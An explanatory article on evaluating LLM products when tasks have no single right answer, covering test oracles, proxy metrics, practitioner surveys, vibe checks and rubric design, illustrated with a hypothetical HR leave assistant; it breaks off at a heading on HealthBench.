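# Specifying correct behaviour when no single right answer exists: proxy metrics and their gap from user experience

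## What it means for a task to have no single right answer

People who build AI systems usually test them by running them on a set of inputs and counting how often the output matches the reference answer for that input. The reference answers are called the *ground truth*, and the share of matches is the *dataset accuracy*. This method suits tasks such as reading a handwritten digit, where one answer is right and everyone can agree on it.

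Large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to text, are mostly used for tasks with no single right answer. They summarise reports, draft letters, give advice and carry out tasks in other software. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a summary of a contract is acceptable. A team that wants to release such a system still has to decide whether it is good enough, and usually relies partly on numbers that stand in for quality. The team therefore has to specify what behaviour is acceptable and find out whether the numbers track the quality users experience.

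Comparison with a reference answer is still the default. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, where a benchmark is a published set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else.

### A leave assistant

Suppose a company gives its employees a chat assistant for questions about leave. The assistant searches the staff handbook, writes its answer from the passages it finds (a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and can file a leave request in the company's HR system. Products like this exist. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed nineteen people who work on LLM products, including chatbots that answer employees' questions.

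Suppose an employee asks how many unused holiday days she can carry into next year. Under the handbook, she can carry over up to five, which she must take by 31 March, and she loses the rest at the end of December. One acceptable reply says only that she can carry over up to five days and must use them by 31 March. Another acceptable reply gives the same limit and date, adds that any days beyond the five lapse at the end of December, and offers to file a leave request for those extra days now.

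Another employee asks whether he gets bereavement leave for the grandmother who raised him. The handbook grants five days on the death of "an immediate family member" but does not define the phrase. Two HR specialists who know the policy well would answer him differently. One would say yes, because his grandmother acted as his parent. The other takes the phrase to cover only partners, parents and children, and would send him to his manager to ask for discretionary leave.

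### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models. Every test needs a way to tell right output from wrong, called a *test oracle*, and many programs have no good one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys decades of attempts to work around this problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If a tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false", the tester needs to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. For the carry-over question, the handbook provides the rule for judging an answer. For the bereavement question, the company has only the conflicting opinions of its HR staff.

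Barr and colleagues treat ground truth as an ideal oracle, G, that always gives the right verdict, and they concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. It is still useful for defining two ways in which a real oracle, D, can fall short:

- D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right: D(a) ⇒ G(a).
- D is *complete* if it accepts everything that is right: G(a) ⇒ D(a).

An oracle could compare the assistant's reply, word for word, with one stored answer about carry-over. If the stored answer is right, this oracle is sound, but it is badly incomplete because it fails the longer reply and every paraphrase. A tester could loosen it to accept any reply containing "five" and "31 March". It would then pass both good replies, but also one that wrongly says the employee must wait until 31 March to use her five days. Much of the work of scoring open-ended output is balancing the risk of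 failing correct replies against the risk of passing wrong ones.

Testers also use partial oracles, which catch some errors without a full account of correct behaviour. One example is a *metamorphic relation*, which compares two runs of the same program. A tester could ask the carry-over question in two wordings and check that the number of days agrees. If it doesn't, at least one reply is wrong, but a match is only weak evidence of correctness because the assistant may be wrong both times. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, describes oracles in general as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

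A language model can also produce different outputs from the same input on different runs. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) therefore distinguishes an *atomic* oracle, which gives a verdict on one run, from an *aggregated* oracle, which combines the verdicts on many. A team might let the assistant's style vary from run to run and still require the right number of carry-over days every time.

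The oracle can also be an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another system's output. Mughal and Bilal point out that "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict was obtained but not what it is based on. A judge that marks "yes, five days" as correct for the grandmother may be applying a rule that HR wrote down, or it may be drawing on whatever its training data contained about bereavement policies. The two verdicts look identical in a table of results. In just over half of the 83 studies in their review, the verdict was not based on any specification. They recommend asking what one would cite to defend the verdict.

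### Three situations that look alike

"No single right answer" can describe at least three different situations, and each does something different to ground truth.

In the carry-over case, several outputs are equally correct, so the ground truth is a set of answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call this the *valid response set*, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. The usual score is the probability that the system's response matches the reference label. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the true score is the probability that the response is in the valid set, and the difference can be large. Suppose 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions have two correct options, and a system always picks a correct option, choosing evenly where there are two. Scoring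 against one label per question would give it 80 out of 100, even though all its answers are correct. In the paper's experiment, on synthetic data, the usual score fell further below the true score as the share of such questions grew.

That framework covers only tasks with a fixed list of options. Nobody can list all the good ways to explain a carry-over rule, so for free text a team has to describe the valid set by its properties. Tasks with more than one valid answer are common, at least in general chat. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered real chatbot queries and had a model sort them by whether they allowed one valid response or several; 26,070 allowed several and 8,817 did not. Creative writing made up more than half of the open-ended group, so a leave assistant would presumably receive a lower proportion of open-ended queries.

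Sometimes outputs differ in quality, but competent people rank them differently. Suppose an exhausted employee asks the assistant how to get two weeks off. One reply sets out her annual and sick leave and offers to file a request. Another begins by suggesting that she talk to her manager or a doctor. HR specialists might accept both as accurate and still disagree about which is better. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses and found that people often disagreed about which was better, in some cases with support spread almost evenly over the options. Such pairs may have no true ranking, only a distribution of preferences. An average can misdescribe that distribution, because a mean of 3 on a five-point scale may come from raters who all found a reply middling, or from one group who loved it and another who hated it.

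Some of this disagreement is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates labels that people assigned for invalid reasons from variation that reflects real ambiguity or differing values. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce the first kind but cannot remove the second, which the paper says should be kept. It cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which pure error accounted for under a quarter of the disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreement to several causes, including requests that can be read in more than one way, matters of taste such as style, and differing views on when a model should refuse.

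In the grandmother case, the standard itself is unsettled. Each HR specialist thinks the other's answer is wrong, so their disagreement is not about taste. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two sources of this problem. Instructions are *ambiguous* if they leave open which interpretation was intended, and *vague* if they leave open where to draw a line. "Immediate family" is vague. In their example of ambiguity, raters must judge whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may recognise an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may recognise a slur from the Second World War.

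They would put both "yes" and "no" in the valid set for that question. This seems right for judging whether a model's reading of a remark is defensible, but it doesn't work well for the leave assistant. If both answers about the grandmother count as correct, an assistant that tells one employee "yes" and the next "no" gets a perfect score, even though the company has treated two bereaved people differently for no reason. Somebody with authority has to choose one answer. Once HR publishes a list of qualifying relatives, the question has a ground truth again, relative to that list, though the list may still be a bad one. Guerdan and colleagues note that a rule such as "derogatory means containing a word from this dictionary" makes every label determinate, but that the evaluation will be misleading if the dictionary is poor.

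Conflicting labels alone don't show why two specialists gave different answers. A simple way to find out is to show each specialist the other's answer. If both call it just as good, the answers are interchangeable. If they call it acceptable but worse, they differ over ranking. If they call it wrong, either the standard is unsettled or one of them has made a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose a similar method for collecting ratings, in which raters select every option they find reasonable instead of having to pick one. A forced choice doesn't record whether a rater who picked "yes" would also have accepted "no".

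### From helpfulness to a number

Arguments about whether an assistant is "good enough" often mix several decisions. Van der Maden and colleagues separate four of them. The *construct* is the quality being assessed. A *measurement* makes the construct observable through an instrument such as a questionnaire or an expert's assessment. A *metric* is a measurement that yields a number. A *criterion* is the threshold at which the result counts as good.

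Helpfulness is a construct. For the leave assistant, a team might define it as follows: after the conversation, the employee knows what leave she can take, and the assistant has correctly filed any request she wanted. Even with that definition fixed, the remaining decisions can go several ways (the thresholds here are made up):

| Measurement | Metric | Criterion | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
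| HR specialists read a sample of conversations and mark each as resolved or not | Share marked resolved | At least 90% | Whether the employee understood the answer |
| Employees click thumbs up or thumbs down | Share of clicks that are thumbs up | At least 80% | Employees who never click; wrong answers that pleased |
| The team checks whether employees contact HR about the same matter within a week | Share who do not | At least 85% | Employees who gave up, or acted on a wrong answer |

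An assistant could pass on one row and fail on another with no change in its behaviour. The thresholds also embed a judgement about how much failure the company will tolerate, which no amount of data supplies. (A criterion in this sense applies to the system's overall score. An *acceptance criterion* is a condition on a single output, for instance that any reply about carry-over must include the deadline.)

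Keeping the decisions apart also shows where each kind of missing right answer causes problems. Interchangeable answers complicate measurement because the instrument has to recognise all of them. Differing rankings cause problems when a team combines many ratings into one metric. An unsettled standard is a problem with the construct itself, which a better scoring formula won't fix. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for separating debates about what a concept should mean from debates about how to measure it, partly so that people without technical training can join the former. An HR specialist or an employee has little chance of objecting to a definition that exists only in a scoring script.

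All the metrics in the table are *proxy metrics*, easily obtained numbers that a team uses in place of the quality it cares about. Some common proxies are even less direct. A team can score whether the assistant found the right handbook passage (*retrieval quality*) or called the leave-request function with the right dates (a *tool-selection score*), but neither score shows that the employee got the help she needed. Using a proxy is reasonable because nobody can observe helpfulness directly, but its usefulness depends on how much evidence it gives about the construct. Bean and colleagues call this *construct validity*. The definition of the construct is often a weakness. Among the benchmarks in their review that came with a definition of what they measured, 47.8% dealt with a contested concept, such as "harmlessness".

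### Feeling helped and being helped

"User experience" also covers two different things. *Perceived usefulness* is how helpful users say or feel a system is. *User benefit* is whether people did better at their task with the system than they would have done without it. The first term comes from research on office software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) found that perceived usefulness correlated with people's use of a system more strongly than ease of use did. This result does not show whether perceived usefulness also correlates with user benefit.

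People can greatly overestimate how much time a chatbot will save. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied short everyday tasks, such as simple arithmetic and naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people in another group to do the tasks with the chatbot or alone. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier tasks, it made people about ten seconds slower. Those who used it reported less mental effort, so whether they benefited depends partly on whether one counts time or effort.

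The people who made the predictions had not just done the tasks, so this comparison concerns expected gains, not the judgments of experienced users. But experience does not seem to have corrected the error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do their first two tasks with AI and others do theirs alone. Those who started with AI were afterwards less inclined to agree that easy tasks would go faster without it, and they chose AI more often.

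Perceived usefulness can itself be a proxy for user benefit, and sometimes a poor one. The employee who asks about leave for his grandmother and gets a kind, immediate "yes, five days" will probably click thumbs up. If payroll later docks his wages for those days, the click will still have accurately reflected how he felt at the time. The company can't avoid the policy dispute by measuring benefit directly, because HR has to decide how much leave he was entitled to before anyone can record whether he received it.

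## Why teams settle for proxy metrics

An employer could follow up with a few dozen people after payroll has run to find out whether the leave assistant helped them. It can't do this every time a developer rewords a prompt, so the developers use a quicker check.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they evaluate *agents*, systems in which a language model works through a task in several steps using software tools. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams with an agent in production or in a pilot. They also ran a survey, which drew 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, not even a private one. They relied on user feedback, live monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five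 teams, one had experts label a benchmark from scratch and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The survey also asked how teams evaluate their agents. Of the 31 people who answered this question, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. They could choose several methods, so the paper's statement that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" goes further than the data. With so few responses, sampling error alone would put the true figure for human checking between about 57% and 86%. The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through Berkeley events, a meetup and professional networks.

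"Human checking" here also covers two activities. Some experts test outputs while the team is developing the agent. Others approve each suggestion in live use, as when an engineer reads an agent's proposed fix before running it. Approving suggestions in live use prevents harm, but the team learns from it how often the agent is right only if somebody records the verdicts.

So most of the interviewed teams had no dataset accuracy that could mislead them. Their proxy for user benefit was usually somebody's approval, and they gave Pan and colleagues three reasons for having nothing firmer:

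- Regulated fields have little public data, and teams that built their own test sets spent months collecting and labelling cases.
- Some products differ for every client. One company's voice agent used each client's own tools and local phrasing, so a standard benchmark was not feasible.
- Feedback can arrive late. An insurance agent's mistakes show up as financial losses or as delays in approving a patient's treatment.

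Pan and colleagues name coding agents as a rare exception, because a compiler and a test suite can check their output within minutes. But when Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers of these agents between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 18 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether the agent's output was good. Teams often score a coding agent by running tests that people wrote earlier for the same code. One interviewee said teams use these tests because they already exist, although the agent may have found a better solution that the tests reject. Others complained that the same setup scored differently on two runs, or that running a full evaluation after every code change cost too much. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies, so a small budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

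### Cost, speed and access

Human judgement is slow even at a company that can afford plenty of it. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 Microsoft employees who were building LLM features, then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff and got 332 responses, 182 of them about LLM work. Of respondents, 76.6% reported spending manual effort on evaluation, and 36.3% agreed that teams lacked proper ways to evaluate. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the first figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, which the survey did not measure. The response rate was below 3%, and people who found evaluation frustrating may well have been more likely to reply.

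*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which automated evaluators score continuously while people audit samples. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, every team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review. The judge attached a confidence score to each response, and experts read the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest.

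There is some evidence for pairing an LLM judge with human reviewers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a business agent had completed its task. For one agent, the judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The paper had no confidence intervals for these figures, so the ranking could be partly due to chance. Still, the results suggest that human review isn't always more accurate than an LLM judge.

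Language model judges are cheap enough that teams also use them for checks better suited to other tools. Nahar and colleagues found teams asking a language model whether generated code was syntactically correct, which an ordinary parser can check. In the same survey, 65.6% of respondents agreed that language model evaluations were unreliable and often needed several attempts.

Privacy rules are another obstacle, and money doesn't remove it. Many of the Microsoft developers were not allowed to read what customers typed or what the model replied, so they mostly counted events, such as whether a user noticed a suggestion, tried it and kept it. They also had a thumbs-up button, but few users click it. Some respondents (24.8%) had tried having a language model read the private conversations and report only how good they were. About half of respondents (49.7%) agreed that metrics from stored test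 cases differed markedly from those gathered in live use. This is their impression, and the survey doesn't show how large the difference was.

### A number that colleagues will accept

Even with enough time and data, colleagues may not agree on what to measure. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews called a meeting to discuss this at a company that makes case-management software. The designers and product managers were talking about user experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on *groundedness*, which is whether the documents the customer provided support an answer. The product managers understood it best, and she said it was the option her colleagues "were rejecting the least". They decided against relevance because people thought it was too hard to measure.

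Groundedness is a sensible goal, but a reply can be perfectly grounded in the handbook without helping the bereaved employee. This would happen if the leave assistant told him only that staff get five days on the death of an immediate family member.

Another participant, who worked on content moderation, wanted a single number that non-specialists could follow. She chose the F1 score, which combines two others. *Precision* (P) is the share of removed posts that deserved removal, and *recall* (R) is the share of posts deserving removal that the system removed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

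F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

She knew that her audience might not understand the F1 formula, but thought that showing precision and recall separately would confuse them more. However, very different systems can get the same F1 score. A filter that catches every harmful post, but is wrong about 40% of the posts it removes, has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. A filter that never removes a harmless post, but misses 40% of the harmful ones, also scores 0.75. Users would complain about censorship with the first filter and about abuse with the second.

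Reporting to a team or manager seems to be a more common reason for evaluation in companies than in universities. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Among survey respondents outside academia, 53% said they evaluated partly to report to their own team or manager, compared with 19% of academics.

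### Habits from earlier systems

Teams use some proxy metrics because they are already established. When Zhou and colleagues asked people how they chose an evaluation, 55% put existing standards and practices among their top three considerations, and 57% always or often used metrics developed for a different task. A common one was BLEU, which was designed for machine translation, where an output can be compared with a reference translation. It counts the word sequences that the two share. Some interviewees had stopped distinguishing the metric from the goal. When asked what made a text generator good, one cited its *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text.

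About half of that survey's respondents worked only in academia, and 77% of all respondents evaluated partly to report results in a paper. This probably explains some of their attachment to familiar scores, which reviewers can compare across papers. It may also explain why 54% of Zhou and colleagues' respondents thought it good practice to run as many automatic metrics as possible, while van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who were building products, tended to pick a few they could act on. At Microsoft, 46.5% of respondents agreed that teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% agreed that many teams used common metrics without asking whether they fitted the product.

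Software engineers expect every *unit test*, a check on one small piece of a program, to pass before release. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees kept having to explain that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable, because they showed the system's limits. Expecting a perfect pass rate is especially harmful when there is no single right answer, since the easiest way to reach 100% is to keep only the cases with one obvious answer. Such a test set would keep the carry-over question and drop the grandmother example. Still, 43.3% of respondents had tried checks that accept a range of outputs instead of one fixed value.

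### One score for each stage

Even a team that measures something close to user experience has to work out what to change when the result is bad. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the *results-actionability gap*, and 17 of their 19 interviewees described it. When one team's test user said a chatbot sounded patronising, the developers couldn't tell whether to change the tone in the prompt, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Numbers didn't necessarily help. The participant whose company had settled on groundedness asked what would happen if the score came out at 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would monitor it for trends.

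An obvious remedy is to score each component. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes how engineers did this for a large corporate client. The client's system had a *router* that read each query and passed it to one or more specialist agents, which fetched documents and wrote an answer. Subject-matter experts labelled test queries for every stage.

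| Stage | What experts labelled in advance | What the team scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Which agents should handle the query | How often the router picked exactly those agents, with precision and recall for each agent |
| Retrieval | Which documents, and which passages in them, the answer needs | The share of fetched documents that were relevant, and the share of relevant documents that the system fetched |
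| Answer | A reference answer | Similarity to the reference, plus checks for false or unsupported claims |

The team scored retrieval and answers only for queries that the router had sent to the right place. Otherwise a routing mistake would also count as a retrieval mistake, and engineers might try to fix a search index that worked. By studying the misrouted queries, the engineers raised routing accuracy from the 70s to the high 80s, in percent. This is good evidence that scoring each stage separately helps people find faults. The account includes no figures on whether users got better help afterwards.

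Scoring the stages this way can mislead a team that looks at each score separately. Suppose the router gets 75 of 100 queries right, and 69 of those receive a good answer, so the answer score is 92%. After some work, the router gets 88 right, and 77 of those receive a good answer. The answer score has fallen to 87.5% because the queries that were previously misrouted are harder to answer. If misrouted queries never get a good answer, eight more users out of a hundred now get one, but 23% still don't, while the dashboard shows 88% for routing and 87.5% for answers.

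Dividing up the work doesn't remove the problem of several right answers either, because it can come back inside a stage. The Microsoft engineers first scored their web-search agent on whether it found the same web addresses as the experts. Addresses change, and equally good pages exist elsewhere, so they moved to comparing the passages it found and the accuracy of its answers. A stage may also score well on a question that the company itself hasn't settled. For the bereavement question, the leave assistant could choose the right agent, fetch the right clause and match the reference answer of whichever HR specialist happened to write it. (Scores for retrieval and for tool use have further failures of their own.)

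A lack of suitable tools also leads teams to settle for proxy metrics. An engineer told Nahar and colleagues that many products could test a single call to a language model, but none handled the loop between the model and the client program around it, so Microsoft had to build its own. Only 38.2% of respondents had tried automated end-to-end tests.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, measuring again, and recording what happened. This lets a team keep a measure that is close to the user's experience and still learn which component matters. But the process is slow if each measurement needs a panel of experts, and then a quicker score for a single stage becomes attractive again.

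### The dispute over vibe checks

Before any of this scoring starts, developers usually try the system and see whether the replies feel right, which they call a *vibe check*. Twelve of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed did this, and one called it irreplaceable. Developers were doing it before the term existed. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents always or often read through generated texts themselves, and only 38% of those usually followed a formal method.

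Some practitioners think competent teams outgrow this. Eugene Yan argues in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* that a team can't improve a product unless it measures whether each change raised accuracy or reduced defects, which a vibe check doesn't do. The programmer Simon Willison, recommending *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), called robust evaluation the most important difference between reliable AI systems and ones whose developers just hope they work.

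Van der Maden and colleagues disagree. They think vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should help teams do them better. They give four reasons:

- Developers build on general-purpose models, and public benchmarks cover little of what any particular product does.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and users legitimately disagree about which are good.
- Familiar metrics no longer point to a repair.
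- New evaluation tools take more time to learn than they seem to be worth.

Not all of these reasons support a lasting need for proxy metrics. The fourth applies to the tools of early 2025, and better tools would remove it. Stage scores already weaken the third, and a team can address the first by writing its own test set. The second is much harder to overcome, because no instrument can measure agreement with a standard that nobody has set. In *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (2025), Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evaluation, adds that people often have to see a system's outputs before they can state what they want from it. He expects this to remain true even with perfect models.

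The interviews can't show whether reading outputs by hand is indispensable or whether teams do it because they are short of time and set in their ways. Developers were doing it in 2022, 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with both explanations. None of these studies compared products built with and without formal scores. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what people said they did, and recruited through professional networks that probably favour people already interested in evaluation. Only three of the twelve who did vibe checks could explain at all clearly what the checks involved.

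More recent research has the same gap. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a literature survey from November, lists several practitioner studies with 8 to 17 participants, including one that interviewed ten people at a single organisation. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) avoids self-report by examining the tests and safeguards in 157 open-source agent projects, but code repositories don't record informal checks, such as a developer trying ten prompts and liking the replies.

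In practice the two camps overlap, because the better vibe checks produce written records or criteria. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud, and gave each a mark in a large spreadsheet. Another participant listed what he had liked and disliked in past outputs and used the list as grading criteria. A third used vibe checks to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses for users to rate. From the other camp, O'Reilly's *evals are not all you need* warns that a few automated graders are no substitute for continually deciding what "good" means for the product.

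Vivek Haldar goes further in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, arguing that a formal human evaluation is a vibe check with more people. The judgement may well be of the same kind, but having several people answer the same written question lets the team see where they disagree, which a lone developer's gut feeling can't show. Discovering criteria by feel seems reasonable, but releasing a product on feel alone is much harder to defend, and the interviews offer no evidence that it works.

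Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, tried to automate vibe-testing. They first surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, about how they choose between models. 82% had vibe-tested models, and 86% had met one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers then rewrote standard coding problems to suit a described user, such as a beginner, and had LLM judges pick the better of two models' answers from that user's point of view. In one pairing, a model's win rate for the beginner was 3% on the original problems, 6% on rewrites that weren't personalised, and 77% on the personalised ones. No actual beginners compared the answers, but if the LLM judges understood what such users want, relying on a benchmark can lead to the wrong choice of model for a particular kind of user.

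## Writing down what counts as an acceptable answer

A developer doing vibe checks may recognise a bad reply but be unable to explain to a colleague what made it bad. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, that other people or an LLM judge can use to grade the same reply.

### From bad replies to criteria

Suppose HR wants a rubric for grading replies to the exhausted employee who asks how to get two weeks off.

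Writing the criteria starts with reading real answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and says teams often delay because they think they need hundreds. For example, HR staff might read forty of an AI agent's replies and give each failure a short name, such as "invented a rule", "filed without asking" or "no next step". They would then rewrite each name as a statement that a grader can mark true or false.

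Rubric criteria need careful wording. The law and finance experts who wrote rubrics for *PRBench* (2025) had to avoid overlapping criteria, so that a reply would not lose points twice for one mistake, and to include everything a grader needs in the criterion itself. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model that writes clinical rubrics is instructed to state the actual value, as in "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL", because "mentions the creatinine value" would also pass a wrong number. Its criteria should also test outcomes instead of tool calls and, when safety is at stake, check that no dangerous recommendation appears.

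HR then sorts the criteria. A reply fails if it misses a hard requirement or does something prohibited, however good the rest is. It earns points on the other criteria according to how well it meets them. Here is a full rubric, with made-up policies and points, applied to the two replies that HR specialists might rank differently. Reply A offers to file a request, and Reply B opens by suggesting that she talk to her manager or a doctor.

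| Criterion | Type | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that annual leave needs her manager's approval | Required | | Yes | Yes |
| Says that more than seven days of sick leave needs a doctor's note | Required | | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests reporting sick if she isn't ill | Prohibited | | No | No |
| Files a request before she has confirmed the dates | Prohibited | | No | No |
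| Offers to file the request | Degree | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests someone she could talk to about the exhaustion | Degree | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says which kind of leave uses up her holiday allowance | Degree | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes fewer than 150 words | Degree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 | 6 |

If the pass mark is 5, both replies are acceptable. Reply A scores higher only because HR gave four points to filing and three to talking. If those two weights were swapped, B would win 7 to 6. Whoever chooses the weights settles the specialists' disagreement in their own favour, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that one reply is better.

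Over many cases, a rubric's exact weights may matter less than its negative criteria. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested rubrics for comparing sets of search results against human verdicts on 2,000 pairs. A model agreed with the humans on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement by 0.3 points, or about six pairs, while removing the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5 points.

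Next, two people apply the list separately to the same replies. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. The two graders might disagree about a reply that ends "take care, and reach out if you need support", because only one of them counts this as suggesting someone to talk to. HR can fix that by requiring the reply to name her manager, a doctor or another specific person. Graders may also need a "not applicable" option. Experts who reviewed criteria from PRBench for *RAR^2* (2026) judged that 13% to 15% did not apply to the given answer.

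Careful wording does not remove all disagreement. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts used a shared rubric that described each score level in words, but they still applied different assumptions and thresholds.

Anthropic advises refining a task that two experts would judge differently. Applied strictly, this advice would again exclude the grandmother question from the test set. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* offers a better rule, that a criterion should check the reasoning when the conclusion is debatable. Two HR specialists who disagree about the entitlement can still agree on whether a reply told the employee that the handbook doesn't define "immediate family" and that HR would have to decide.

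### Criteria drift

The last step is to revise the list, and this revision may never end. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build LLM products use a prototype tool to write criteria and grade a model's attempts to pick out the entities mentioned in tweets. Participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading kept leading them to change those criteria, which the researchers named *criteria drift*.

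Participants both added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether to allow entities taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

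The participants spent one session on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may reflect unfamiliarity. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria changed in response to the model's outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different ones. They compare this to courts, which never fully settle their standards because new cases keep arriving. On this view, a team can't finish the specification before seeing outputs, but it can date each version of the rubric and regrade old replies after a change so that scores from different months remain comparable.

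Drift can also lower the standard. A participant who moved from "all" to "most" might have worked out what she needed, or she might have got used to what the model could do. To help tell which, she can ask whether her reason for the change would still hold if the model were better. If HR stops requiring answers to mention the doctor's note because the assistant keeps leaving it out, that reason would not hold for a better model, and employees still need to know about the note.

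### Alternatives to a rubric

Rubrics take time to write, and simpler methods are sometimes enough.

If good answers are short and come in a few versions, a team can store several reference answers. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six experts independently answered each question. Their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, so a score based on similarity to the references could penalise a model for length alone. *WHBench* grades answers with a 23-criterion rubric.

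A team can also use ordinary code to check properties that every good answer shares, such as the limit and the deadline in any reply about carry-over. These checks suit cases where an error shows up as a missing or forbidden detail. They are quick to run and repeatable, but easy to make too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark where "96.12" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After people fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. A check can also fail to capture what someone means by a criterion. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted "Nike" instead of "#Nike" and another wanted Nike left out altogether. Both got the same check, which searched for the "#" character.

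*Metamorphic tests*, such as asking the carry-over question in two wordings, need no reference answer. A tester can also check that the answer changes when it should. If she gives the assistant a copy of the handbook with the limit raised from five days to eight, the assistant should answer eight. If it still answers five, it is not taking the number from the handbook. These tests are most useful where people disagree about the answer but agree on what should affect it. Both HR specialists would presumably accept that leave for a grandmother shouldn't depend on whether the employee is a man or a woman.

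In a *pairwise comparison*, a grader sees two replies and picks the better one. This works well for choosing between two versions of a product, or for judging a quality that people recognise more easily than they can describe. Van der Maden and colleagues recount that Google's NotebookLM team found rating scales inadequate for judging whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, partly because humour depends heavily on context. But the better reply may still be unacceptable, and developers can't learn what to fix from the grader's choice alone.

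Pairwise comparisons and rubrics can also produce different rankings. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models generate hypotheses, ranked 31 entries both ways, and 28 changed place. The top three in pairwise comparison each fell three places under the rubric, while the benchmark's own reference entry rose from eighth to first. Many rubric scores were bunched near the top of the scale. The paper therefore recommends pairwise comparison for ranking systems and rubrics for diagnosing them, which seems sensible.

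### HealthBench

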